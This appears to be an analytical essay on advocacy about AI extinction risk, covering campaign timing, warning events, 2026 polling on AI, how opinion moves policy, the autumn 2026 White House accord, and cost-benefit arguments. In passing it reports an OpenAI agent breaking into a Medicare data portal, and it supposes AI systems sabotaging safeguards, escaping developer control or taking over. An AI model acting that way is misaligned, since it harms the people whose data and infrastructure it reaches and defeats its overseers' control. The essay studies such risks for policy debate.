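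Jesse Richardson argued in March 2025 that people worried about AI should not wait for 2028 to try electoral politics. Experienced party campaigners know who their base is, which voters might switch, which messages work and how their side usually fails, but a movement against AI risk knew almost none of this. Richardson thought people could learn it only by running real campaigns, and suggested starting with the 2026 midterms. Starting early would let the movement gain experience before an election in which losing would matter more.

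The midterms have now provided some of that experience, which a later section examines. Richardson was not confident that this work should take priority over other efforts, and there are good reasons for doubt. Practice is useful only if there is a later contest, so anyone who thinks the decisive choices will have been made by 2028 has little reason to value it. Opponents also learn from each election. And a public defeat can persuade politicians that an issue has no votes behind it, which leaves later campaigns worse off than if no one had tried.

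### Saving political capital for later

Campaigners who want AI companies to pause often hear that pushing too early will waste the best chance of a pause. People usually attribute this argument to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes. But in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he was discussing when to pause AI development, not when to talk to voters.

Shulman argues that a pause is most useful when AI is powerful and improving very fast. Once AI automates AI research, six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference, because systems might by then be able to sabotage the safeguards around them. Political support for strong measures would also be greater once everyone could see what AI could do. Pausing early could use up an opportunity that would be "much more impactful later on".

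He was especially worried about voluntary pauses. If only the most cautious companies stopped, the least cautious would gain influence, and if only America stopped, its rivals would catch up. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. He also supported making companies report the training of powerful new models to the government, which would help officials step in later without slowing progress much. For any given amount of public support, he would first ask for measures like these, which improve safety without greatly annoying people who want faster progress.

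So Shulman gave a reason to choose carefully what to ask for, but no reason to stay quiet. Elmore reports that Shulman later clarified in a private message that he was objecting to unilateral pauses. Another participant in that discussion took the interview to mean that he would prefer even a universal pause to come later. Under either reading, a campaign could start now and ask for a pause that takes effect when AI reaches some threshold. Waiting is also less attractive in December 2026 than it was in 2024, because Shulman wanted to save the pause for when AI speeds up AI research, and by some estimates this has begun.

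The remaining disagreement is whether political influence runs out when people use it. Elmore thinks support for a pause will grow as more people hear of the idea, and that nobody can time a request that precisely anyway. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in 2022, citing research that found American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to find the next ones easier to pass. The comparison is useful, but presidents who win repeatedly may simply be popular or have large majorities. Because the research concerns people who won, it also provides little evidence about a small movement that asks for something drastic and is refused. If winning attracts support, early defeats could weaken such a movement.

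Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) describes a case in which haste did harm. Some advocates believed that Congress wouldn't act in time, so they turned to the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI. In Green-Lowe's view, the order reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because companies could report that a model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. Green-Lowe also argues that going around Congress made it harder to pass the laws that should have followed. A reader defended the order, arguing that a company that must report bad results has an incentive to avoid them. President Trump has since repealed the order.

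### Preparing for a warning event

Many people expect governments to do little until AI causes a visible disaster. On this view, campaigners could save their money until voters are paying attention. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* describes two tactics for people who expect public attention to rise. They can stall until it does, or try to make it rise sooner. Leicht is sceptical of the theory behind both tactics, that policymakers will become interested when the public does and will then follow the public's views.

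*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that waiting for a disaster is a mistake because people won't see it as a warning unless they already know what such an event would mean. If a power grid failed because an AI system had escaped its developers' control, someone who had never heard of that possibility might blame hackers, the electricity company or a foreign government.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists what has to go right for an event to lead to effective action. The event must be likely to happen, and must happen early enough. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and respond by wanting to restrain AI development, not by wanting more AI for protection. A workable policy must be ready, with well-placed people to argue for it.

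Few of the disasters people usually imagine would meet all of these conditions. A pandemic created with AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never be able to prove that AI was involved, just as they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments would probably use AI to fight the outbreak, which could make AI more popular. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. Armed robots are frightening too, but people have gradually been getting used to them during the war in Ukraine.

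Cyberattacks do better in some ways. In 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems without touching its controls, but the resulting petrol shortages made the attack a national event. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid had cut electricity for a few hours and got little attention outside the security world. The public reacts to disruption of daily life, whatever the technical details. But the natural response to an AI-assisted attack is to buy AI-assisted defences, and if a hostile country was responsible, the public would direct most of its anger at that country.

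Campaigners can't control most of these conditions, and shouldn't want a disaster to happen. They can have a policy ready and influence whether people connect the event with AI. Green-Lowe says the Center for AI Policy mainly worked on having a policy ready, by drafting legislation and discussing it with congressional staff before a crisis, though it also asked for immediate action. Opponents of genetically modified crops were similarly prepared. They had been organising since the 1980s, so they could make use of the events of 1997 and 1998 that brought the issue to wide attention. Repeated warnings may leave people less shocked when a prediction comes true, but this probably matters little, because those who dismissed the prediction will still be surprised.

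Attention can also fade quickly. In mid-2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* said the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 had opened a brief window in which policymakers were paying attention but worried about the wrong risks. Its author, Segerie, thinks people rarely change their minds until they have heard a message several times from different people. If so, a campaign that starts only after a warning event may not have time to repeat its message often enough before attention fades.

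*Warning Shots*, an essay from summer 2026, argues that action on AI doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting on other dangers because their own lives weren't at stake. AI could kill them and their families, so they should treat it like the threat of war once they understand it. The essay's best example is nuclear weapons, because governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one. But that understanding also led the United States to build the bomb as fast as it could. One reader objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something vivid happens, but thought that realistic fiction might be vivid enough.

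### Crying wolf

If outreach has to start before a disaster, some of its warnings will come too early. A researcher raised this worry in 2023, soon after leading scientists and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. If dangerous AI were more than ten years away, people in 2028 would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the politicians who had spoken up would look foolish. Leaders would then be hardest to convince as the real danger approached.

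The reply at the time was that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the worry silly. This has held up well so far, since progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. But predicting that AI will become powerful is different from predicting that it will cause a disaster, and the better AI gets without a catastrophe, the easier it is to say that the warnings were wrong. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, has said that people are starting to discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended.

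Critics seldom cite a specific prediction that failed. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI might become smarter than people within five to twenty years, which nobody can call false before 2043. An advocate who asked on Twitter for examples of failed predictions received none that were both specific and clearly wrong, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. The advocate thought the clearest case of crying wolf was the protest group StopAI, which had reportedly claimed that every model trained above a certain amount of computing power risked causing extinction. The advocate could not verify that report. The advocate also faulted a think tank for proposing strict rules with a threshold so low that it covered models already in public use.

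Voters may remember a call for precaution as a prediction. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, which leaves a two-in-three chance that it won't. A campaign that turns this estimate into a slogan about the coming year will therefore probably look wrong, even if the estimate was reasonable.

The timing model gives a rough estimate of when losing voters' trust matters. Suppose the quick campaign relies on alarming dates, and its effect becomes −2 from 2030 onwards because voters feel misled. Its value falls only from 5.9 to 5.5 on the short timeline, but from 1.05 to −0.65 on the long one, where it does more harm than good. People confident of a short deadline therefore have little reason to worry about a backlash, and they are also the people most tempted to use alarming dates. Anyone less sure can admit that the date is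 uncertain and explain why preparation has to start anyway. This sacrifices little if the deadline is near and protects the campaign's reputation if it is not.

Even a successful campaign may later look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits, and governments spent billions on the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

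## Agreement and importance: when public opinion moves governments

The third premise of the argument for persuading voters is that governments act when enough voters care. Most polls about AI instead measure how many people agree with a given statement. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters on both their agreement with statements about AI and the importance they gave the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it among their top two issues.

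If 25 of those 27 points are people who don't rank AI highly, only about 2% of voters both expect extinction and treat AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everybody else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but the two groups barely differ. If the pattern held for newly convinced voters, persuading another tenth of the electorate that extinction is likely would raise the share who rank AI in their top two by about 0.2 percentage points. Most voters who did rank AI highly didn't expect extinction, and presumably had other dangers in mind. Job losses are an obvious candidate, since 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

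The 25% also includes voters who rank AI third, behind rent and healthcare, so "don't care" is too harsh. Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger seems theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

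### What Americans agreed with in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

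Concern about survival is also common. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

A majority would like more regulation too. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In April, most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China, which is the usual argument against regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that 70% of the 1,741 voters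 in the firm's February survey expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive. But a year earlier most voters had also told the firm that they wanted America to keep its lead, so politicians on either side of the argument can cite a majority.

These views are not new, which matters for judging what moved the White House in the autumn. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the differences between their results mean little. A pollster who repeats one question gives better evidence of change. When Pew first asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the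 excited by about two to one. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes cooled this year after two years of improvement.

Opinion changed fastest on data centres, which people can see. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new ones in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer, with mostly the same respondents both times. Over the same four months, the share who thought the government had done too little on AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance.

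### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It asked them about much the same policy in several ways, so the results show how much people's answers depend on the question.

| What the AI Policy Institute asked | Support for holding back more powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% |
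| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Supporters of a ban could truthfully quote the 63% and opponents the 21%. Part of the drop from 82% may come from the format, since people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't offered an alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) openly reports this variation. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, and support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. These results suggest that voters prefer some binding rules to none, but that most haven't decided which rules they want.

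Adding a "neither" option also changes the result. In a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, AP-NORC let people answer "neither", and 39% did, leaving the parties at 21% and 23%. Even small changes in wording can matter. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, pessimists about AI's long-term impact on society outnumber optimists by 39% to 18%, but optimists about AI's "future development" outnumber pessimists by 44% to 41%.

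Questions about extinction vary the most. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov had just asked a similar question with no time limit, and 44% called extinction somewhat or very likely. Comparisons between YouGov's 2023 results and later polls suggest opposite trends, and neither comparison is reliable. Fear of extinction seems to have fallen sharply if that 44% is compared with The Argument's 27%, but to have risen enormously if the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race are compared with Quinnipiac's 73%. People can be concerned that something could "potentially" threaten survival without thinking it likely.

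How pollsters find their respondents also affects how reliable the results are. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, which anybody can join, while AP-NORC, Annenberg and Quinnipiac started from random samples. Roser excludes opt-in polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its random panel, the figure was 3%. Careless clicking most easily inflates the figures for rare and extreme beliefs. So an opt-in poll showing that 86% want an off switch is probably right that most people want one, but a finding that a small percentage expect extinction within ten years is less trustworthy.

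### How high AI ranks

Pollsters measure salience in several ways. Gallup asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and Gallup (2026) was still using it in July. An issue scores well on this question only if people think of it unprompted. The Argument asks people to choose their top two issues, which also forces them to leave others out. Pew asks voters to rate each issue separately, so a respondent can call all of them very important.

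In early 2026 Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. AI was still far from the top in the autumn. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first in Gallup's polling on 29 October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In Pew's October survey, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

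In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue, but people can predict this without intending to change their own vote.

AI could also become an influential issue without being any voter's top concern. A voter who cares most about living costs may blame data centres for the electricity bill, and a pollster would record that as concern about prices. A small group can also achieve a lot by voting on a single issue, as gun owners in the United States have for decades. The 6% in The Argument's poll might therefore help a campaign more than the 27%, provided they want the same thing. Someone who ranks AI highly because of layoffs may have little interest in a treaty with China.

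### What people think about extinction itself

Low salience could mean that people don't think extinction would be especially bad. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everybody dying.

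Longtermists think the difference between 80% of humanity dying and everyone dying is greater than the difference between no one dying and 80% dying, because only extinction rules out all later generations. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary respondents agreed. Most were thinking about the people who would die, and most of those deaths occur even if 20% of humanity survives. When the question was about zebras, over 40% thought extinction was uniquely bad. The share was similar for humans if the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It rose to about three-quarters when participants were told that the survivors would go on to build a far better world.

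The study shows that people have no fixed objection to valuing the future, but mostly don't think about it unless something draws their attention to it. Participants thought governments should prevent extinction and saw the deaths alone as reason enough, so the study doesn't show that they are indifferent to it.

In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, a set of six studies, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later asked people in the United States and China how high a priority preventing human extinction should be. Respondents wanted society to spend much more on it, but saw it as one important problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change how people ranked it.

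The Argument's poll is a reason to doubt the 30% threshold, which suggests that voters would put extinction first if they accepted the estimates of people like Greenblatt or Christiano. Voters who call extinction likely presumably think the chance is above 30%, yet hardly any of them put AI in their top two. They may expect extinction to be far off, or doubt that any candidate could help. They may also say "likely" to a pollster without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

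The Rethink Priorities survey supports that last explanation. In a separate question about how much they worried about AI in daily life, 72% of respondents said only a little or not at all. Worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do general harm than with expecting it to cause extinction. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI.

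Researchers also asked Americans in 2023 why they disagreed with the public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most common reason, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, and 22% thought AI wasn't a threat yet. 23% denied that AI would cause extinction. The objection that AI isn't a threat yet should weaken as AI improves, but the one about other priorities may not, because there will always be other problems.

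### When governments follow opinion

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies of whether policy follows what the public wants. Opinion had some effect in about three-quarters of the cases tested. The effect was larger on issues the public cared about, and interest groups didn't cancel it out.

Burstein also noted that this evidence favors prominent issues, because researchers study issues that pollsters ask about, and pollsters ask about issues that are already prominent. *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, Burstein's 2014 book, instead examines a random sample of proposals before Congress. Nobody had polled the public on many of them. Public opinion therefore helps the average proposal much less than it helps the famous ones.

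*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states and found that state law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Here too, the match was better on more salient issues. Even large majorities often failed to get their way, so government may not do more about AI even though 68% agree that it has done too little.

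Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains who wins when the public isn't paying attention. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile company takeovers, which few voters follow, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got what they wanted because legislators deferred to their greater knowledge of the subject, which mattered more than campaign donations. When the public started paying attention, politicians had a reason to overrule the managers.

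Voters could easily come to care about AI without following the details of its regulation. The AI Policy Institute's off-switch question didn't specify a mechanism, so a legislator could satisfy the 86% with a law that requires almost nothing. Whether the switch works depends on definitions, inspections and penalties, which very few voters will read about and which the companies understand best. A campaign that raises salience still needs people involved when officials write these details.

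Success creates a different problem. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) describes how the public's demand for a policy changes as governments supply it:

R = D − P

How much more policy the public wants is the difference between the level it would ideally like and the level it already has. Suppose voters would like AI rules of strength 60 on a scale of 100 and currently have 20, so they want 40 more. If a new law raises the strength to 45, they want only 15 more, and fewer of them will tell a pollster that the government has done too little, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending and on a group of social programmes. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found that governments in the United States, Britain and Canada respond more to opinion in the areas voters care about most.

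The model suggests that small victories can harm a campaign with a short deadline, because a weak law could use up much of the demand that might have produced a strong one. But demand (R) falls only if people notice the policy, and they seldom notice changes on issues they aren't following. Low salience therefore makes politicians less likely to act, and also makes any action less likely to satisfy the public. A small victory does the most harm when it gets a lot of publicity but has little substance.

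Other researchers doubt that ordinary voters have much influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. J. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. The reply weakens the claim that the rich rule, but it doesn't prove that the middle class influences policy, because the effects of the two groups can't be separated when they want the same thing.

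Even leaving rich voters aside, it is hard to tell whether politicians follow the public or the public follows politicians. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that many voters first choose a politician and then adopt that politician's views. Policy can also appear to follow opinion when the same event changed both.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This is good evidence that opinion can change votes, at least on one fairly obscure bill. Later, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' views on several issues. Only 11% did, and they were no more accurate about those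 views afterwards. Together, these results suggest that AI campaigners would probably achieve more by bringing a legislator local polling on a particular bill shortly before the vote than by publishing another national poll showing that people are worried.

### The White House in autumn 2026

Within a few months in 2026, the American government changed its tone on AI risk. Early in September, insiders at Anthropic warned of disaster. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In early October Trump announced an AI task force, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long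 as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

The change was limited. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). But work on the accord continued, and Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

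Public opinion is a plausible explanation because the midterm elections were on 3 November. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the New York Times/Siena poll, and their two-point lead was within the margin of error. But 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Trump had good reason to stop calling the danger a hoax if he wanted to protect his party's small lead.

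The timing fits less well. About two-thirds of Americans had thought AI was moving too fast since at least February, and an opinion that stayed the same can't by itself explain a change in late September. AI becoming more important to voters could explain it, but the issue still ranked far below the economy in October. AP-NORC published its figures nine days after the signing, so they can't have prompted the accord, though the White House may have had private polls. The hard line on 19 November looks like what a politician would say after an election. The December deadlines don't fit that explanation, because the next federal election was almost two years away.

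Incidents explain some of the government action that public opinion doesn't. In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials' private knowledge may also help explain the urgency in early December. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had told the American government first. Such knowledge can explain the September accord only if officials already knew about something similar by then, and there is no public evidence that they did.

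The companies' interests best explain the policy's form. A voluntary accord gives companies a say in what they promise and gives the government no new power to block a dangerous model. AI investors had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect friendly candidates and lobby for light rules, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). But in mid-September some company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. That went further than anything Trump accepted, so a president who listened only to them might have signed something stronger.

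The most likely account is that warnings and incidents put AI on the agenda, the approaching election made it politically risky to dismiss, and the companies, along with Trump's worry about China, kept the response voluntary. One case can't prove this account. If it is right, voters mainly discouraged the government from dismissing AI and had little influence over what it did instead. The standards due in January will be a useful test, because they could add real obligations or merely describe what the companies already do.

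A new poll could provide another test of Wlezien's model. If voters have noticed the accord, fewer of them should now think the government has done too little, even if nothing has changed inside the companies. AP-NORC finished its interviews the day before Trump signed the accord, and Annenberg's last survey was in July, so neither could measure the public's reaction.

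## Arguing from future generations or from people alive today

Campaigners can give voters two moral reasons to care more about extinction. A catastrophe would kill them and their families, and it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Longtermists put most weight on those later lives, but *The Psychology of Existential Risk* found that most people overlook them unless somebody brings them up.

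### Why governments can't follow the longtermist argument

The longtermist argument multiplies a reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of future lives at stake. Given Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. A government that valued those lives as highly as present ones could justify letting several million of its own citizens die to achieve that reduction. Shulman and Thornley therefore say that the argument justifies too much.

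Their examples are less violent. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a tiny risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and who train to restart civilisation. To afford all this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon vote the government out.

Longtermists can reasonably reply that someone can think people matter equally whenever they live and still believe in limits on what a state may take from its citizens. Many people who think foreigners matter equally, for example, don't want their government to give them most of its budget. But this reply doesn't help a finance ministry much, because it leaves open how much a billion dollars must reduce the risk to be worth spending.

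### The calculation for people alive today

Governments already put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death when they make policy on road safety and pollution. American agencies estimate how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, mainly from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million per life saved, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

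Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, using the lowest value of a life:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the decade's risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
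4. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. The benefit might come only after ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package easily passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. With the figures Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

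The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand (0.1%), which nobody can check. The package breaks even at a risk reduction of about 0.077 percentage points on the cautious figures, counting only Americans alive today, so a fairly small error could mean that its costs exceed its benefits. The more generous figures leave far more room for error.

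The case for pandemic measures doesn't need such a guess. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

The economist Charles Jones did a similar calculation for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. In most of the scenarios Jones tried, spending at least 1% of national output every year was justified with no weight on future generations. That would be about $280 billion a year, roughly seven times the yearly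 cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. The exceptions combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. Jones also had to guess how much spending would reduce the risk. His central case assumes that spending a full year of national output would remove half of the risk that spending could ever remove.

### Shelters and other things only the future needs

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't support everything longtermists want. The clearest example is a shelter where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

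Ord's estimate of a 3% risk of an engineered pandemic over a century comes to about 0.3% per decade. At that risk, a shelter for 10,000 people would save about 30 lives per decade on average. At $11.8 million each, those lives are worth about $360 million, or $36,000 per place. A shelter that could keep people alive for years without outside help would surely cost more. Longtermists would build it anyway, because those 10,000 people might be the ancestors of everyone who lives afterwards.

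Shulman and Thornley would justify public spending on shelters by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. One precedent is the Justice Department's assessment of rules on access for disabled people, which considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the long-run future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Over a decade, that would be $1.65 million for each place in the imaginary shelter. Longtermists' public task would then be to persuade people to want to give the $5. But the $5 is only an illustration, and it is easier to tell a pollster you would pay than to accept the tax.

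Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists not to lobby privately for more than this compromise, partly out of respect for other citizens' preferences. They also worry that people who suspect longtermists of wanting to burden people alive today will exclude them altogether, which would be worse for both present and future generations.

They think longtermists would give up little, because each extra safeguard tends to reduce risk by less than the one before. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects over 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. Expensive measures therefore reduce the risk by less once the cheap ones are in place.

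This works well for pandemics, but slowing AI down has a cost that the calculation leaves out.

### When people alive today might prefer speed

Shulman and Thornley budget at most $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. Holding AI back for years, as Plan A would, also delays any cures and wealth it could bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since they will all otherwise die of something. On that basis, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

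A rough calculation shows when delaying superintelligence would benefit people alive today. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, and that a takeover would kill everyone. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so about 7.5% would die during a ten-year delay. The delay is then worthwhile for the living only if it lowers the risk of takeover by more than 7.5 percentage points. On Greenblatt's later estimates, Plan A lowers the risk by 26 points, well above this threshold. For someone who puts the initial risk at 2%, Plan A lowers it by about 1.2 points, which is too little. A longtermist would accept the delay in both cases. The threshold is lower if AI's medical benefits are smaller or slower to arrive.

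A critic in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that the analysis examines one moral consideration in isolation and doesn't claim it is the whole truth. The objection is strong because people alive today do have those wishes. Still, if a campaigner appeals only to voters' own survival and doesn't convince them that the risk is high, some may reasonably decide they want AI sooner.

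### "Long-termism" or "existential risk"

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander advises philosophers to be open about their real motives, but he prefers to tell everyone else about the danger to their own lives. Listeners then argue about how likely they are to die soon rather than about moral philosophy, and he would welcome that argument.

Alexander also thinks the two outlooks seldom lead to different choices about real projects. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse saves about 7,000 present lives in expectation, and good charities could save that many for around $30 million. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore pay at most $30 million for that chance. Alexander doubts that longtermists are asking for more than this, since $30 million should buy a much larger reduction in risk.

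MacAskill replied that campaigners should promote both ideas and see which catches on, because the best message depends on the audience and is hard to predict without testing. He prefers to promote the goal he believes in rather than a means to it. For example, people who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help animals. Similarly, people who learn how powerful AI could be, but don't care about later generations, may decide that the benefits to them outweigh the risk and push for faster progress. Bostrom's paper has since made that worry more concrete.

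MacAskill also cited early message tests in which longtermist messages did about as well as ones about existential risk. One of the three most popular messages was that the odds of "your children or grandchildren" facing a threat were uncomfortably high. None of the three mentioned people living thousands of years from now, and a commenter pointed out that two of them stressed risk more than the long term.

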